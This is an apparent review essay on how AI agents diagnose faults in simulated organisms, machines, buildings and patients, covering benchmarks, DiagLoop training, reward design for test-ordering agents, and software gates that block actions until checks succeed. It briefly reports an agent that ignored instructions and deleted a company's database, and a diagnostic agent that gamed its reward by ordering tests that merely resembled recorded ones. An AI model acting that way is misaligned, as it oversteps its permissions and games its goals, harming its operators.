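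The agent must submit its diagnosis before it tests any cure, and cannot change the diagnosis afterwards. Without this rule, it could try cures until one worked and then blame whichever gene it had changed.

That would often be a mistake, because a cure can work without touching the fault. Suppose that gene A normally holds back gene B, and that B raises a trait:

Healthy: A active → B held back → trait normal

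Faulty: A stuck low → B too active → trait too high

Cured: A still stuck low → B dampened → trait normal

An agent that wrongly thinks B is stuck high will dampen it and see the trait return to normal. Boosting A first would have exposed the mistake. In these organisms an experiment overrides the fault, so if A is stuck low, boosting it holds B back and the trait falls. If B is stuck high, it doesn't respond to A and the trait stays high. An experiment whose result depends on which fault is present is called discriminating.

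*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper that introduces the simulation, includes a session in which Claude Opus 4.6 made this kind of mistake. The model blocked the genes in four groups of five, found two groups that affected the abnormal trait, and moved on to single genes. After 21 experiments it concluded that G012 was stuck high. It then blocked G012, and every trait returned to normal. But the real fault was G018, which was stuck low. Blocking a gene that is already stuck low should change little, so a search that begins by blocking genes can easily miss this fault.

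### Better at curing than at diagnosing

These are the average scores on 20 organisms of medium difficulty. Naming the right gene but the wrong kind of fault earns half a point.

| | Diagnosis | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
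| Simple program | 10% | 70% |

The simple program blocks each gene once and adds up the effects. It cured more organisms than three of the language models, which suggests that finding a cure is the easier task. Only one diagnosis is right, while more than one change may restore the trait. Still, cures rarely came by chance. A program that ran no experiments scored 20%, little more than the 15% for no treatment at all. (No treatment can score above zero because in three organisms the abnormal trait was so close to normal that noise could carry it back.)

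With only 20 organisms, the diagnosis scores are imprecise. The margin of error for Opus is about 24 percentage points either way. The cure score counts only the traits that were initially abnormal, so a cure that pushed a healthy trait out of range could still earn full marks. Gogleva and colleagues have since fixed other problems in the simulation and warn that some results may change. All seven models are now at least a generation old.

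### More experiments and available evidence

Gogleva and colleagues analysed 420 sessions across seven models and 60 organisms at three difficulty levels to find out why the diagnoses failed. From here on, only a fully correct diagnosis counts as right.

Running too few experiments doesn't seem to explain why agents missed the fault. Within each model, sessions with more experiments than usual ended in the right diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer. Models that ran more experiments did diagnose better on average, but they may simply have been better models. The comparison within models is not quite conclusive, because an agent may run more experiments on an organism it finds difficult, which would hide any benefit.

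Some faults might also have been impossible to identify. The researchers checked this by simulating every possible fault and experiment. In 14 organisms, only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms. In 39, other faults fitted too, but experiments could rule them out. The remaining seven had another fault that no available experiment could distinguish from the true one, so the cause was identifiable in 53 of the 60. The models did about as well on the 39 organisms where experiments were needed to rule out other faults (30%) as on the 14 where only one fault fitted (31%), so having several possible faults cannot be the whole difficulty. An agent also doesn't know how the genes are connected, so it may not recognise that a fault fits the symptoms.

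In organisms where experiments could rule out at least one rival explanation, agents ran such an experiment before giving a diagnosis in 91% of sessions, but only 30% of those diagnoses were right. The evidence usually came from changing a single gene or signal, and agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing it.

The 91% figure overstates how well informed the agents were. About 24% of their experiments were discriminating, compared with 19% of experiments chosen at random. At the random rate, ten experiments would include at least one discriminating one about 88% of the time, so agents could have come across this evidence without looking for it. A single discriminating experiment may also rule out only one of several rival explanations, which may not be the one the agent later blames.

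The study's own example has this weakness. An agent tested G008 in three ways and blamed it, even though each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. But none of the single-gene experiments it ran before the diagnosis separated the two faults by the margin the study requires. The agent ran a decisive experiment only after submitting its answer.

Faults in signals provide clearer evidence. A signal stuck on can have the same effects as a gene stuck high. Switching the signal on can tell them apart, because nothing should change if it was already on. Gogleva and colleagues report that agents ran this test in 36 of the 56 sessions where a signal was at fault, but never made a fully correct diagnosis. A lack of change is easy to dismiss, since switching on an unimportant signal would also have no effect.

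Other scientific agents also neglect evidence they have collected. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 runs with three models from 2024 and 2025. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records analysed. Only 26% of the records showed an agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it. A language model labelled the reasoning steps, so these percentages depend on its labels.

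### Working out what each cause predicts

A result can distinguish two causes only for someone who knows what each would have produced, since the likelihood ratio depends on both. Gogleva and colleagues tested whether this was the missing step by giving models evidence from earlier sessions, with varying amounts of help:

| What the model received | Right answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
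| One decisive result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 97% to 100% |
| A full record of experiments, two possible faults and what each predicts | 88% to 100% |
| The full record and the two possible faults | 51% to 74% |
| The full record only | 37% to 77% |
| Nothing: the model ran its own experiments | 9% to 58% |

The records typically contained 22 experiments, and the models could find a decisive result among them if they knew what results to expect from each fault. Without that information, every model did worse, and the weakest was barely better than chance at choosing between the two faults. When the researchers assigned the models a diagnosis and showed them a result that contradicted it, most models dropped the diagnosis at least 94% of the time.

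The researchers conclude that the models struggle to predict what competing faults would produce. This is a reasonable reading, but the test was demanding. The models had to infer from the record how the genes were connected, and answer in no more than about 750 words. They might have done better with longer answers, or with code to simulate the organism. Qwen 3.5 also scored 53% when choosing between two faults but 77% when naming the fault without options. If prediction were the only obstacle, naming the fault should have been harder.

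Sonnet could still make some kinds of prediction accurately. On the medium organisms, it correctly predicted 92% of trait values after changes to two genes that it had not tried changing together. Those predictions were about the organism as it existed. Comparing two faults also requires predicting how the organism would behave with a fault it may not have, which is closer to Pearl's counterfactual questions.

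Models were also poor at recognising weak evidence. When both faults predicted almost the same result, the right answer was that the experiment could not distinguish them, but models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the result, although the difference was within the noise.

Collecting good evidence mattered too. On the same organisms, GPT-4o made the right diagnosis 9% of the time from its own experiments and 37% of the time from the records, nearly all of which came from sessions run by Opus. Opus was right 58% of the time in both cases.

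*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to find the variables that directly affect an outcome, attributes most of their errors to their choice of experiments. In the simpler version, the researchers attributed 94% of the errors they could classify to experiment design and the rest to interpretation of the results. One model found the right variables in 14 of 15 cases when it received well-controlled data, but in only nine when it received the same amount of data without those controls.

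The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues attribute each error to the first step that failed, so their results don't show whether an agent that designed a bad experiment would also have misread a good one. Their task also requires agents to hold other variables fixed, whereas changing one gene can be enough to tell two faults apart in an organism. Teaching agents to choose better experiments may therefore not be enough if they still cannot tell what the results imply. DiagLoop addresses the problem of interpreting results by training a small model on the results to expect from each cause.

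### Testing a suspect in both directions

Agents correctly diagnosed the true cause 71% of the time when they had changed it in both directions, for example by both blocking and boosting a gene, but only 4% of the time when they had changed it in one direction. All seven models showed this pattern, and no agent correctly diagnosed a cause it had never tested.

This would plausibly help because a gene stuck low should respond strongly to boosting but hardly at all to blocking, while a working gene that affects the same trait would often respond to both. An agent that only blocks the stuck gene may conclude that the gene doesn't affect the trait.

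But the researchers did not decide which agents tested both directions, so the result is only an association. An agent that already suspects the right gene has a reason to test it again, so good reasoning may lead to the second test rather than result from it. Researchers could check this by requiring a random half of the agents to test every gene they suspect in both directions before submitting a diagnosis.

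Faulty signals also explain a small part of the difference, because agents can switch signals on but not off and so can never test them in both directions. Excluding the 36 sessions in which agents tested a faulty signal would raise the 4% only to about 6%.

### Tests that confirm a guess

Agents may also choose uninformative tests because they are trying to confirm their current guess. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. In 1960 Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" and learn little. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", which would disprove the guess.

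In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar puzzles to 11 models and found that the models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. Models that did this less tended to solve more puzzles. Prompts to consider opposites or a second rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned at length before answering. The other five gained less from the prompt about opposites and did worse on average with the prompt about a second rule.

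A test that fits the agent's guess can be useful. If the guess were "even numbers going up by two" and the true rule also required every number to be below ten, trying 8, 10, 12 would disprove the guess. A test helps when the possible causes predict different results, even if the agent hopes for a "yes".

*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, October 2026) measured how often agents choose tests related to their current guess. The study simulated an espresso machine with nine possible faults and eight sensors. On each turn, an agent guesses the fault and chooses an action and a sensor to read. If the guess is right, the game ends. Otherwise the agent learns that it was wrong, sees the results and tries again.

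The 12 agents chose confirmatory actions in about half of their turns. This is usually wasteful in this game, because the agent already knows that its guess was wrong by the time it sees the result. It would learn more from an action that tells the remaining faults apart.

However, the study defines "confirmatory" broadly. A language model gave that label to any action likely to produce evidence that would help confirm the guessed fault, and the opposite label to actions unlikely to produce relevant evidence. A test that could disprove the guess might therefore count as confirmatory. The figure is better evidence that agents kept investigating their current guess than that they avoided tests that might disprove it.

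The espresso machine also has two faults that look alike, since a broken heating element and a thermostat stuck off both leave the boiler cold. The voltage at the element distinguishes them. It is 120 volts if the element is broken and zero if the thermostat is stuck. Agents saw this reading before their first guess but still mistook a broken element for a stuck thermostat about 38% of the time, and made the opposite mistake about 46% of the time.

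Agents could sometimes improve a diagnosis by reconsidering the sensor readings they already had. McCabe and colleagues had a second model judge each explanation and send weak ones back, for up to ten tries. The accuracy of the first diagnosis that Nemotron 120B submitted to the machine rose from 32% to 65%.

### When a cure is enough

A patient who has recovered may not care which gene was at fault. If a treatment restores what matters, does no harm elsewhere and keeps working as long as the patient needs it, finding the cause may not be worth the effort. During an outage, a repair that only restores service can also be enough for the moment.

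The cure scores do not establish all of this, because they measure only the share of abnormal traits that returned to normal at one moment and under one set of conditions. Three further tests would reveal inadequate cures.

The simplest check is to stop the treatment, where that is safe, and see whether the problem returns. If an agent dampened B while A was stuck low, the trait will rise again once the treatment stops. The same would happen if the agent had boosted A, because boosting overrides the fault only while the treatment continues. Recurrence therefore shows that the fault is still there, but not that the diagnosis was wrong. Recurrence matters most when someone expects a permanent repair or when continuing the treatment is expensive.

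Changing the context tests the diagnosis better. Suppose A also holds back a third gene, C, which affects another trait only when a certain signal is on. With B dampened, the organism looks healthy until the signal comes on and C pushes that trait out of range. Boosting A could have prevented this. Only someone who knew A was at fault could have predicted the trouble. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) cites work by Richens and Everitt that connects reliable prediction across many kinds of intervention with having a causal model. The paper also cautions that passing a limited set of tests does not prove a model has identified the causes.

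The last test is for side effects. B might support another trait, which would fall too low when B is dampened. Checking the other two traits would catch this in the simulated organisms, but in a real patient or factory the harm may appear somewhere nobody is measuring.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) includes some of these problems in a test of newer models. Agents have 15 experiments to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or data centre, and are scored on a true objective they cannot see. In some cases, one control improves the reported outcome but not the true objective. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 12 models tested, found a good fix in 78% of these cases. It found one only 6% of the time when a partial cure could look like success, either because two independent causes each explained part of the loss or because a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another.

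GPT-6 Astra found a good fix in about 53% of all cases, but it also described the causes well enough to pass in only 43% of all cases. About a fifth of its good fixes came with an inadequate explanation, so newer models can also repair a system without understanding it. In another set of simulations, *CausalGame* (2026), agents sometimes reached good results by luck, and only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning.

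Knowing the cause can also make a cure more likely. In the cloud drills, Clark and colleagues found that repairs worked more often after a correct diagnosis, though this could be partly because those faults were easier. In an experiment reported in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), giving five software-repair agents an account of how each fault led to the failure raised the share of successful repairs from 48.5% to 70.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of the gain may have come from extra information, because the accounts drew on developers' tests that three of the agents never saw.

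A wrong explanation can do further harm if an agent stores and reuses it, as SDO might with a mistaken playbook. An agent that has dampened B would be safer recording only that this lowered the trait in one organism, and not naming a cause until an experiment has ruled out the alternatives.

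## DiagLoop: training a small model on faults that look alike

The models that diagnosed simulated organisms were poor at predicting what each possible cause would produce. Training on cases that differ only in the finding that matters might teach them to do this better. DiagLoop, a method from Zhejiang University, applies this idea to diseases and to faults in buildings' heating and cooling systems. Researchers had earlier tried the idea on film reviews.

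### Film reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The models often relied on words that have no bearing on the verdict. In the training reviews, "horror" appeared more often in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so the models used these genre words to predict the verdict.

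The researchers paid crowd workers to rewrite about 2,400 reviews. Each worker had to reverse the verdict, keep the review coherent and change nothing else. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the description of a scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers then trained the models on both versions.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. The rewritten versions still contain the word, but 70 of them are positive. Half of the 200 reviews are therefore negative, so "horror" no longer predicts the verdict. "Worst" still does, because workers had to remove it to make a review positive.

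For one type of neural network, these were the shares of test reviews it judged correctly:

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Rewritten test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79% | 56% |
| 19,000 originals | 86% | 68% |
| 1,700 originals and their rewritten versions | 82% | 92% |

Adding 1,700 rewritten reviews helped far more on the rewritten test than adding 17,000 ordinary ones. Part of the gain may come from learning the workers' habits, since the same pool of workers wrote the test reviews. Another model could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77% of the time, which suggests such habits may be detectable. But training on both original and rewritten reviews also helped in almost every test on unedited reviews and posts from Amazon, Yelp and Twitter.

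Later results were less favourable. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. Edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary new ones, and sometimes made models worse on especially difficult cases. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that models did poorly on kinds of edit missing from their training. The edits could also strengthen misleading patterns already in the data. Both results suggest that pairs need to vary in many ways, which is slow when people write them by hand, since a single review took about five minutes.

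*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent method that does not change training. When a question arrives, the method edits the misleading feature and combines the model's answers to the different versions. It requires someone to know in advance which feature is misleading.

### How DiagLoop builds a case

In *DiagLoop*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) replaced the human editors with a large language model and a set of written rules. They could not rely on real records, because serious faults are rare and most records give the diagnosis without the reasoning behind it. The rules come from engineering standards or medical guidelines and describe a system's parts and sensors, how it should operate, and which signs each fault or disease produces.

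Training repeats this cycle:

1. A program picks a cause and a setting, then varies the case in up to three ways. It can move the fault to an unusual setting or replace it with a different fault. It can also reveal, add or hide readings while the fault stays the same.
2. A teacher model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, receives the cause and writes the evidence that this cause would produce, with a reference answer.
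3. A checker compares the case with the rules. It admits the case only if the evidence is sufficient and the reference answer rules out the relevant look-alike causes. The teacher may revise a rejected draft.
4. A student model, Qwen3-8B, sees only the evidence. It names the symptoms, builds a causal chain from them to the possible causes, and picks one cause while excluding the others.
5. The checker finds the first of these three stages that the student got wrong.
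6. The student tries again from that point, and reinforcement learning rewards what it gets right.
7. The program creates more cases of the kind the student found hard.

The teacher never approves its own cases. The checker looks up structured facts in the rules and uses a language model only to match free text to them.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a valve stuck closed in an air-conditioning system. The valve admits chilled water to a coil that cools the air passing over it, so when the valve sticks closed, the air stays too warm. A fouled coil, one too dirty to absorb heat properly, also leaves the air too warm, but cleaning the coil would not fix a stuck valve.

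| | Valve stuck closed | Fouled coil |
|---|---|---|
| Air leaving the coil | Too warm | Too warm |
| Command to the valve | Open | Open |
| Position the valve reports | Closed | Open |

The reported position is the finding that distinguishes the two causes. If the teacher left it out, both causes would fit the evidence, and the checker should reject the case.

### Why building a case is easier than diagnosing it

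Zhang and colleagues tested the same teacher model on both tasks. When it diagnosed building faults from the evidence, its reasoning met all the checker's criteria in 41.6% of cases. When it started from a known cause and wrote the evidence and reasoning, 78.4% of its first drafts passed. For diseases, the figures were 38.2% and 74.9%. With up to three rounds of revision, more than 90% of the drafts passed in both fields.

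Someone who knows that the valve is stuck closed can work forward through the rules to the warm air and the reported position, but someone who starts from the warm air has to consider every fault that could produce it and find a reason to reject all but one. The teacher therefore does the easier job of working forward from a known fault, and its results become exercises in which the small model has to work back from the symptoms to the fault.

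The written rules could account for some of the gap if the teacher had them only when it built cases. Building a case is not trivial even with the rules, as more than a fifth of the first drafts failed. Without the checker, those errors would have gone into the training data.

### From the first mistake to the next round of cases

The checker stops at the student's first mistake because everything after it may rest on a false premise. In the valve example, training would continue differently depending on where the student went wrong:

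- In naming the symptoms, the student reports a normal water flow, although the evidence includes no flow reading. The teacher removes the invented reading, and the student writes a new chain and conclusion. Both can earn a reward.
- In the causal chain, the student claims that dirt on the coil is holding the valve closed. The teacher corrects the chain, and the student can earn a reward only for its conclusion.
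- In the conclusion, the student still lists a fouled coil as a possible cause. The teacher does not help, since a correction would give away the answer, and the student writes the conclusion again.

The reward is a weighted count of the criteria that the student's new text meets, minus a penalty for unsupported claims:

reward = (weight of each criterion × 1 if met, 0 if not), added up − penalty × unsupported claims

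The reward gives the most weight to a valid causal chain and an adequate root cause. Text from the teacher receives no reward, so the student gets no credit for a correction it did not make. The reward therefore also does not directly train the stage that the teacher repaired. The student learns that stage mainly through ordinary supervised training on reference answers to new cases.

To choose those cases, the program calculates a weakness score for each combination of stage and type of variation. The score combines how often the student fails there first with how often it still fails there after an earlier stage has been repaired. For example, if the student often keeps a wrong cause when a case contains extra readings, the next round will include more such cases. Every type keeps some share of the new cases, and the student revisits cases it has mastered so that it does not forget them.

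Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding the separate criteria instead of only the final outcome raised the share of fully correct reasoning by 3.1 percentage points for building faults and 2.6 for diseases. Supervised training on the same repaired answers achieved 71% of the gain from reinforcement learning for building faults and 66% for diseases, so the training material mattered more than the reinforcement learning itself.

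Training corrected mistakes least often in the third and last stage, where the student has to rule out look-alike causes. After training on building faults, the student passed the stage it had originally failed, without help, in 79% of cases when that was the first stage, 65% when it was the second and 53% when it was the third.

### Results on building faults and diseases

The building test has 26,175 cases from eight systems, covering 91 types of fault. The disease test uses 128,800 patients from DDXPlus, the collection behind MedEinst. None of these cases appeared in the training. "Reasoning" in this table is the share of cases in which all three stages were correct:

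| | Building faults: cause | Diseases: cause | Building faults: reasoning | Diseases: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 46.86% | 51.24% | 14.31% | 16.48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, the teacher | 77.80% | 78.74% | 70.47% | 54.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.05% | 82.34% | 72.60% | 57.08% |
| Student, supervised training on checked cases | 90.26% | 78.85% | 80.37% | 64.78% |
| Student, DiagLoop with misdirected cases | 92.45% | 78.37% | 88.07% | 67.98% |
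| Student, full DiagLoop | 94.66% | 79.84% | 91.97% | 70.23% |

Most of the improvement came from simply training on checked cases. The full method added another 4.4 points of accuracy for building faults but only 1 point for diseases. It improved the reasoning more, by 11.6 points for building faults and 5.5 for diseases. The reasoning also matters if an engineer has to decide whether to trust a diagnosis before replacing a part.

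The small student outperformed its teacher on all four measures. This is possible because the teacher already knew the answers when it built the cases the student learned from. Claude named more diseases correctly than the student, but its reasoning was fully correct less often. The student had an advantage in the comparison of reasoning because it had practised this three-stage format on thousands of cases. Giving the commercial models examples or the written rules helped, but they remained at least 7.8 points behind the student.

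However, the student had practised on the conditions in the test. Its training covered normal operation, the 91 building faults and 49 diseases, which is how many DDXPlus contains. As with the Brazilian residents who practised telling look-alike diseases apart, nobody knows how much the training would help with a cause it had left out. It did carry over to building systems whose equipment configurations were missing from the training, where DiagLoop beat supervised training by 3.4 points in accuracy and 8.2 in reasoning.

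The evidence from real patients is limited. On 100 published case reports, experts judged the reasoning fully correct in 64 cases for DiagLoop and 57 for supervised training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Misdirected cases, added readings and changed causes

More training of any kind might have helped, so Zhang and colleagues built a control that changed only the targeting. They measured the student's weaknesses and created the same number of cases, but for each weakness they used cases designed for a different one. For example, a student that struggled to rule out look-alike faults might get more practice in reading symptoms.

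This misdirected version scored 3.9 points lower on reasoning for building faults and 2.3 points lower for diseases. It still kept about two-thirds of the reasoning gain over supervised training for building faults and nearly 60% for diseases. Aiming the cases therefore helped, but the rest of the cycle contributed more. For diseases, the misdirected version was no more accurate than supervised training, so aiming may matter most for choosing between easily confused diseases.

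Aiming the new cases also reduced the number needed. The full method reached a preset target with 64% fewer new building cases and 58% fewer new disease cases than a version that spread them evenly.

Of the four kinds of variation, added confounders mattered most. These are extra readings that complicate the diagnosis without changing the cause. Leaving them out lowered the reasoning score by 4.2 points, while leaving out cases with hidden readings lowered it by 1.9. The rewritten film reviews had no equivalent, because every edit reversed the verdict. A model trained only on pairs with opposite answers could learn that any unusual detail should change its answer. Confounders give a model practice in keeping a correct diagnosis when a new detail is irrelevant.

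Two further tests use pairs of cases similar to MedEinst's. In the first, the readings changed but the cause did not, and the student had to get both cases right. DiagLoop beat supervised training on this test by 8.7 points for building faults and 7.2 for diseases. In the second, the cause changed and the student had to change its answer to match. DiagLoop's gains there were 6.3 and 5.4 points.

A model that is more accurate on single cases will also get more pairs right, even if it has no special skill with look-alikes. If the two answers in a pair were independent, the rise in accuracy for building faults from 90.26% to 94.66% would increase the share of correct pairs from 81.5% to 89.6%, a gain of 8.1 points compared with the 6.3 observed. For diseases, the same calculation gives a gain of only 1.6 points, well below the observed 5.4. The calculation is rough because the pairs were separate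 from the main test, but it makes the disease result better evidence that the student learned to change its answer when the cause changes.

### Written rules and supplied evidence

DiagLoop needs someone to write down how each cause produces its signs. This is feasible for air-conditioning and many diseases, but not where people know only that certain signs tend to go with certain faults. The rules may also be incomplete. For example, a specification of Knight Capital's trading system could easily have left out the disused Power Peg. The checker relies on the same rules as the teacher, so it cannot catch errors in them.

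Experts reviewed 1,500 cases and found that the checker had wrongly accepted 4% to 5% and wrongly rejected 7% to 8%. It correctly identified the student's first mistake in 87% of building cases and 85% of disease cases. In the others, training may have restarted from the wrong place.

DiagLoop's most important limitation for training agents that have to investigate is that it supplies the evidence. Some cases hide readings, but the checker accepts a case only if the remaining evidence is enough for a diagnosis. The student learns what a closed valve implies, but it doesn't learn to check whether the valve is closed, because no case requires it to check before answering.

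### Agents trained to order their own tests

In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, DiagAgent, to decide what to look for. It starts with a patient's complaint and history. On each turn it either orders a test or gives a diagnosis, which ends the case.

Hospital records contain only the tests that doctors ordered, so an agent that requested any other test would get no result. Qiu and colleagues solved this with DiagGym, a second model trained on about 114,000 patient records. Given the patient's final diagnosis, DiagGym generates a plausible result for any test. Three physicians rated 100 of its sequences of results, and a majority judged 95 of them consistent.

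DiagAgent's reward has three parts:

reward = 1 if the diagnosis is right + 0.5 × test match + 0.1 if it finishes within 12 turns

The test match compares the agent's tests with a reference list drawn from the patient's record. It is twice the number of tests that appear on both lists, divided by the total length of the two lists. If the agent orders four tests and three of them are among the six on the reference list, the match is 6/10, which earns 0.3. A right diagnosis with no matching tests earns up to 1.1, while a wrong one with a perfect test match earns at most 0.6.

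These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 750 patients:

| | Average turns | Test match | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 10% | 17% |
| Supervised training on recorded cases | 8.0 | 40% | 45% |
| Brief supervised start only | 8.4 | 35% | 36% |
| Then reinforcement learning, diagnosis reward only | 4.5 | 33% | 60% |
| Then reinforcement learning, with the test reward too | 5.5 | 44% | 61% |

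The untrained model usually diagnosed too early. Supervised training taught it to order tests, but reinforcement learning led to much better diagnoses with fewer tests. The reward for matching tests barely changed accuracy, though it brought the agent's choice of tests closer to the doctors'. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 63%, more than ten points ahead of any untrained competitor. On 1,507 cases from other sources it scored 64%, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

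Although training rewarded only the diagnosis, the agent did not learn to guess without testing. This is probably because the patients had many different diseases, so a standard guess would rarely have been right.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the agent in the simulator where it had trained. Since DiagGym is given the diagnosis when it generates a result, its results may point to the answer more clearly than real ones would. They trained the agent only to diagnose. In one case it quickly identified a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, a life-threatening emergency, but did not call for resuscitation or alert the surgeons.

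### Rewarding tests that help

Matching the doctors' tests is an imperfect goal because a recorded test may have been routine and a useful test may be missing from the record. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave a small bonus only when another model judged that the requested tests could tell the candidate diseases apart. Of these rewards, this one comes closest to rewarding a discriminating finding.

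On difficult pathology cases, their 7-billion-parameter model included the right disease in its first list of candidates 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the larger DiagAgent. But after seeing test results, it ranked the right disease first only 38% of the time, about the same as DiagAgent (37%) and less often than a 32-billion-parameter general reasoning model (48%). Hua and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of using negative results to rule out diseases. When they compared rewards, they varied only the part for the diagnosis, so the comparison does not show what effect the bonus for tests that distinguish between diseases had.

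*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent credit for a test from the patient's record only if its next diagnosis was at least as close to the true one as its current diagnosis, measured on a map of related diseases. Compared with a reward for matching the record, this reduced the share of tests followed by a worse diagnosis from 15.2% to 4.6%.

Accuracy was about the same with the new reward as with the matching reward. On the main evaluation set, it was 77% with the new reward, 75% with the matching reward and 69% with no reward for tests. On a set of rarer diseases, both test rewards gave 73%. About 60% of the agent's tests moved its diagnosis neither closer to the truth nor further from it. Some of these may have usefully confirmed a correct diagnosis, but Hsu and colleagues also see the figure as a sign that the agent still had trouble interpreting results. GPT-5.4,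 without this training, scored 81% on the main set and 82% on the rarer diseases.

Training also produced two habits that resemble the problem it was meant to solve. When Hsu and colleagues gave partial credit for tests similar to the recorded ones, the agent learned to order tests that sounded like them but served different medical purposes. Without a setting that encouraged varied choices, it tended to order the same common tests whatever the patient's symptoms.

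None of these three rewards includes a test's cost or possible harm, so they do not teach an agent when a check is worth doing. Newer work has started to address this. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), agents diagnose real emergency patients with chest pain, pay for each piece of evidence and decide when they have enough. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) also lets agents defer the decision, and tests whether the diagnoses they do make stay within a set error rate.

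## Rules that block an action until a check has been made

Training can make a model more likely to check the cause before it acts, but the model may still skip the check. A gate, which is a rule in the software around the model, blocks an action until a specified check has succeeded, without changing the model.

Most agents act by sending a structured request to a tool, such as "restart this service" or "close this account". A gate intercepts the request, looks up whether the required check has succeeded, and passes the request on or refuses it and gives the reason. After a refusal, the agent can make the check and try again. The forcing functions that Croskerry recommends for doctors have the same purpose. A written instruction can require the same check, but a model can ignore instructions, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted the company's database.

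A gate is only as reliable as the facts it uses. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that takes its facts from the records of the system the agent is acting on, so an agent cannot pass it just by claiming that a customer has approved a request. Each approval covers one exact request, applies only to the current state of the records, and can be used only once.

### Verifying a customer before changing an account

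*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate on agents that serve customers of a simulated bank. Another model plays the customer. The agent consults the bank's rules and changes its records, for example to close an account or file a dispute. Before any change, called a write, the agent should verify the customer's identity and log the verification. A task succeeds only if the bank's records are exactly right at the end, which typically takes eight correct writes.

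The gate was a single rule. If the agent attempted a write with no successful verification in the log, the software stopped the write and prompted the agent to verify the customer first. The researchers compared this agent with two others running on the same model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. One had no gate, and the other had to follow a fixed order of work.

| | Tasks with a write before verification | Task success | Cost per task |
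|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.0091 |
| Gate on writes | 0% | 49.0% | $0.0224 |
| Fixed order of work | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.0155 |

None of the gated agent's 467 writes came before verification. At the ungated agent's rate, about seven would have. The gate guarantees this result as long as its code works, so the more informative finding is that task success did not fall. However, each agent attempted the 97 tasks only once, so a real loss of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

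DeepSeek-v4-Pro also seldom made the mistake that the gate prevents. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote too early in 41.7% of tasks. Written guidance on the bank's procedures reduced this to 15.6%, but Haiku's task success also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. Lim and colleagues did not try the gate on Haiku, which would have been a harder test of whether an agent recovers after a refusal. The rates also depend on which model plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash wrote too early in 32.0% of tasks with a weak model in that role and in 10.4% with a stronger one.

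Gates can raise task success when a forbidden action would spoil the result. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four gates to simulated airline booking tools, which carried out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbade it. One gate blocked cancellations that the policy did not allow, and another blocked changes to records the agent had not read. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older model, and from 61.2% to 71.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers repeated only the GPT-4o mini test to confirm its result.

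Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 requests, all correctly. Another of the four gates was right only 5% of the time, so operators need to audit each gate separately. Reddy and colleagues found that gates added little where the tools already enforced their own rules.

### Why the fixed order of work failed

In the stricter design at the bank, each conversation went through greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. Code determined which stage the agent was in and limited the tools it could use there. If the agent reached the execution stage without verifying the customer, the code sent it back.

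This rule controlled the stage, not the write itself. A write could still go through if the code misjudged the stage, or if the model attempted one while the code classified the model as giving advice. The design therefore allowed early writes in 4.4% of tasks even though it restricted the agent heavily.

The stages also made the agent perform worse. The share of writes with the right details fell from 72% to 53%, and one wrong write usually fails the task. The agent repeated a failing request at least four times in a row in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 1.1% without the stages. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the code was hindering the model.

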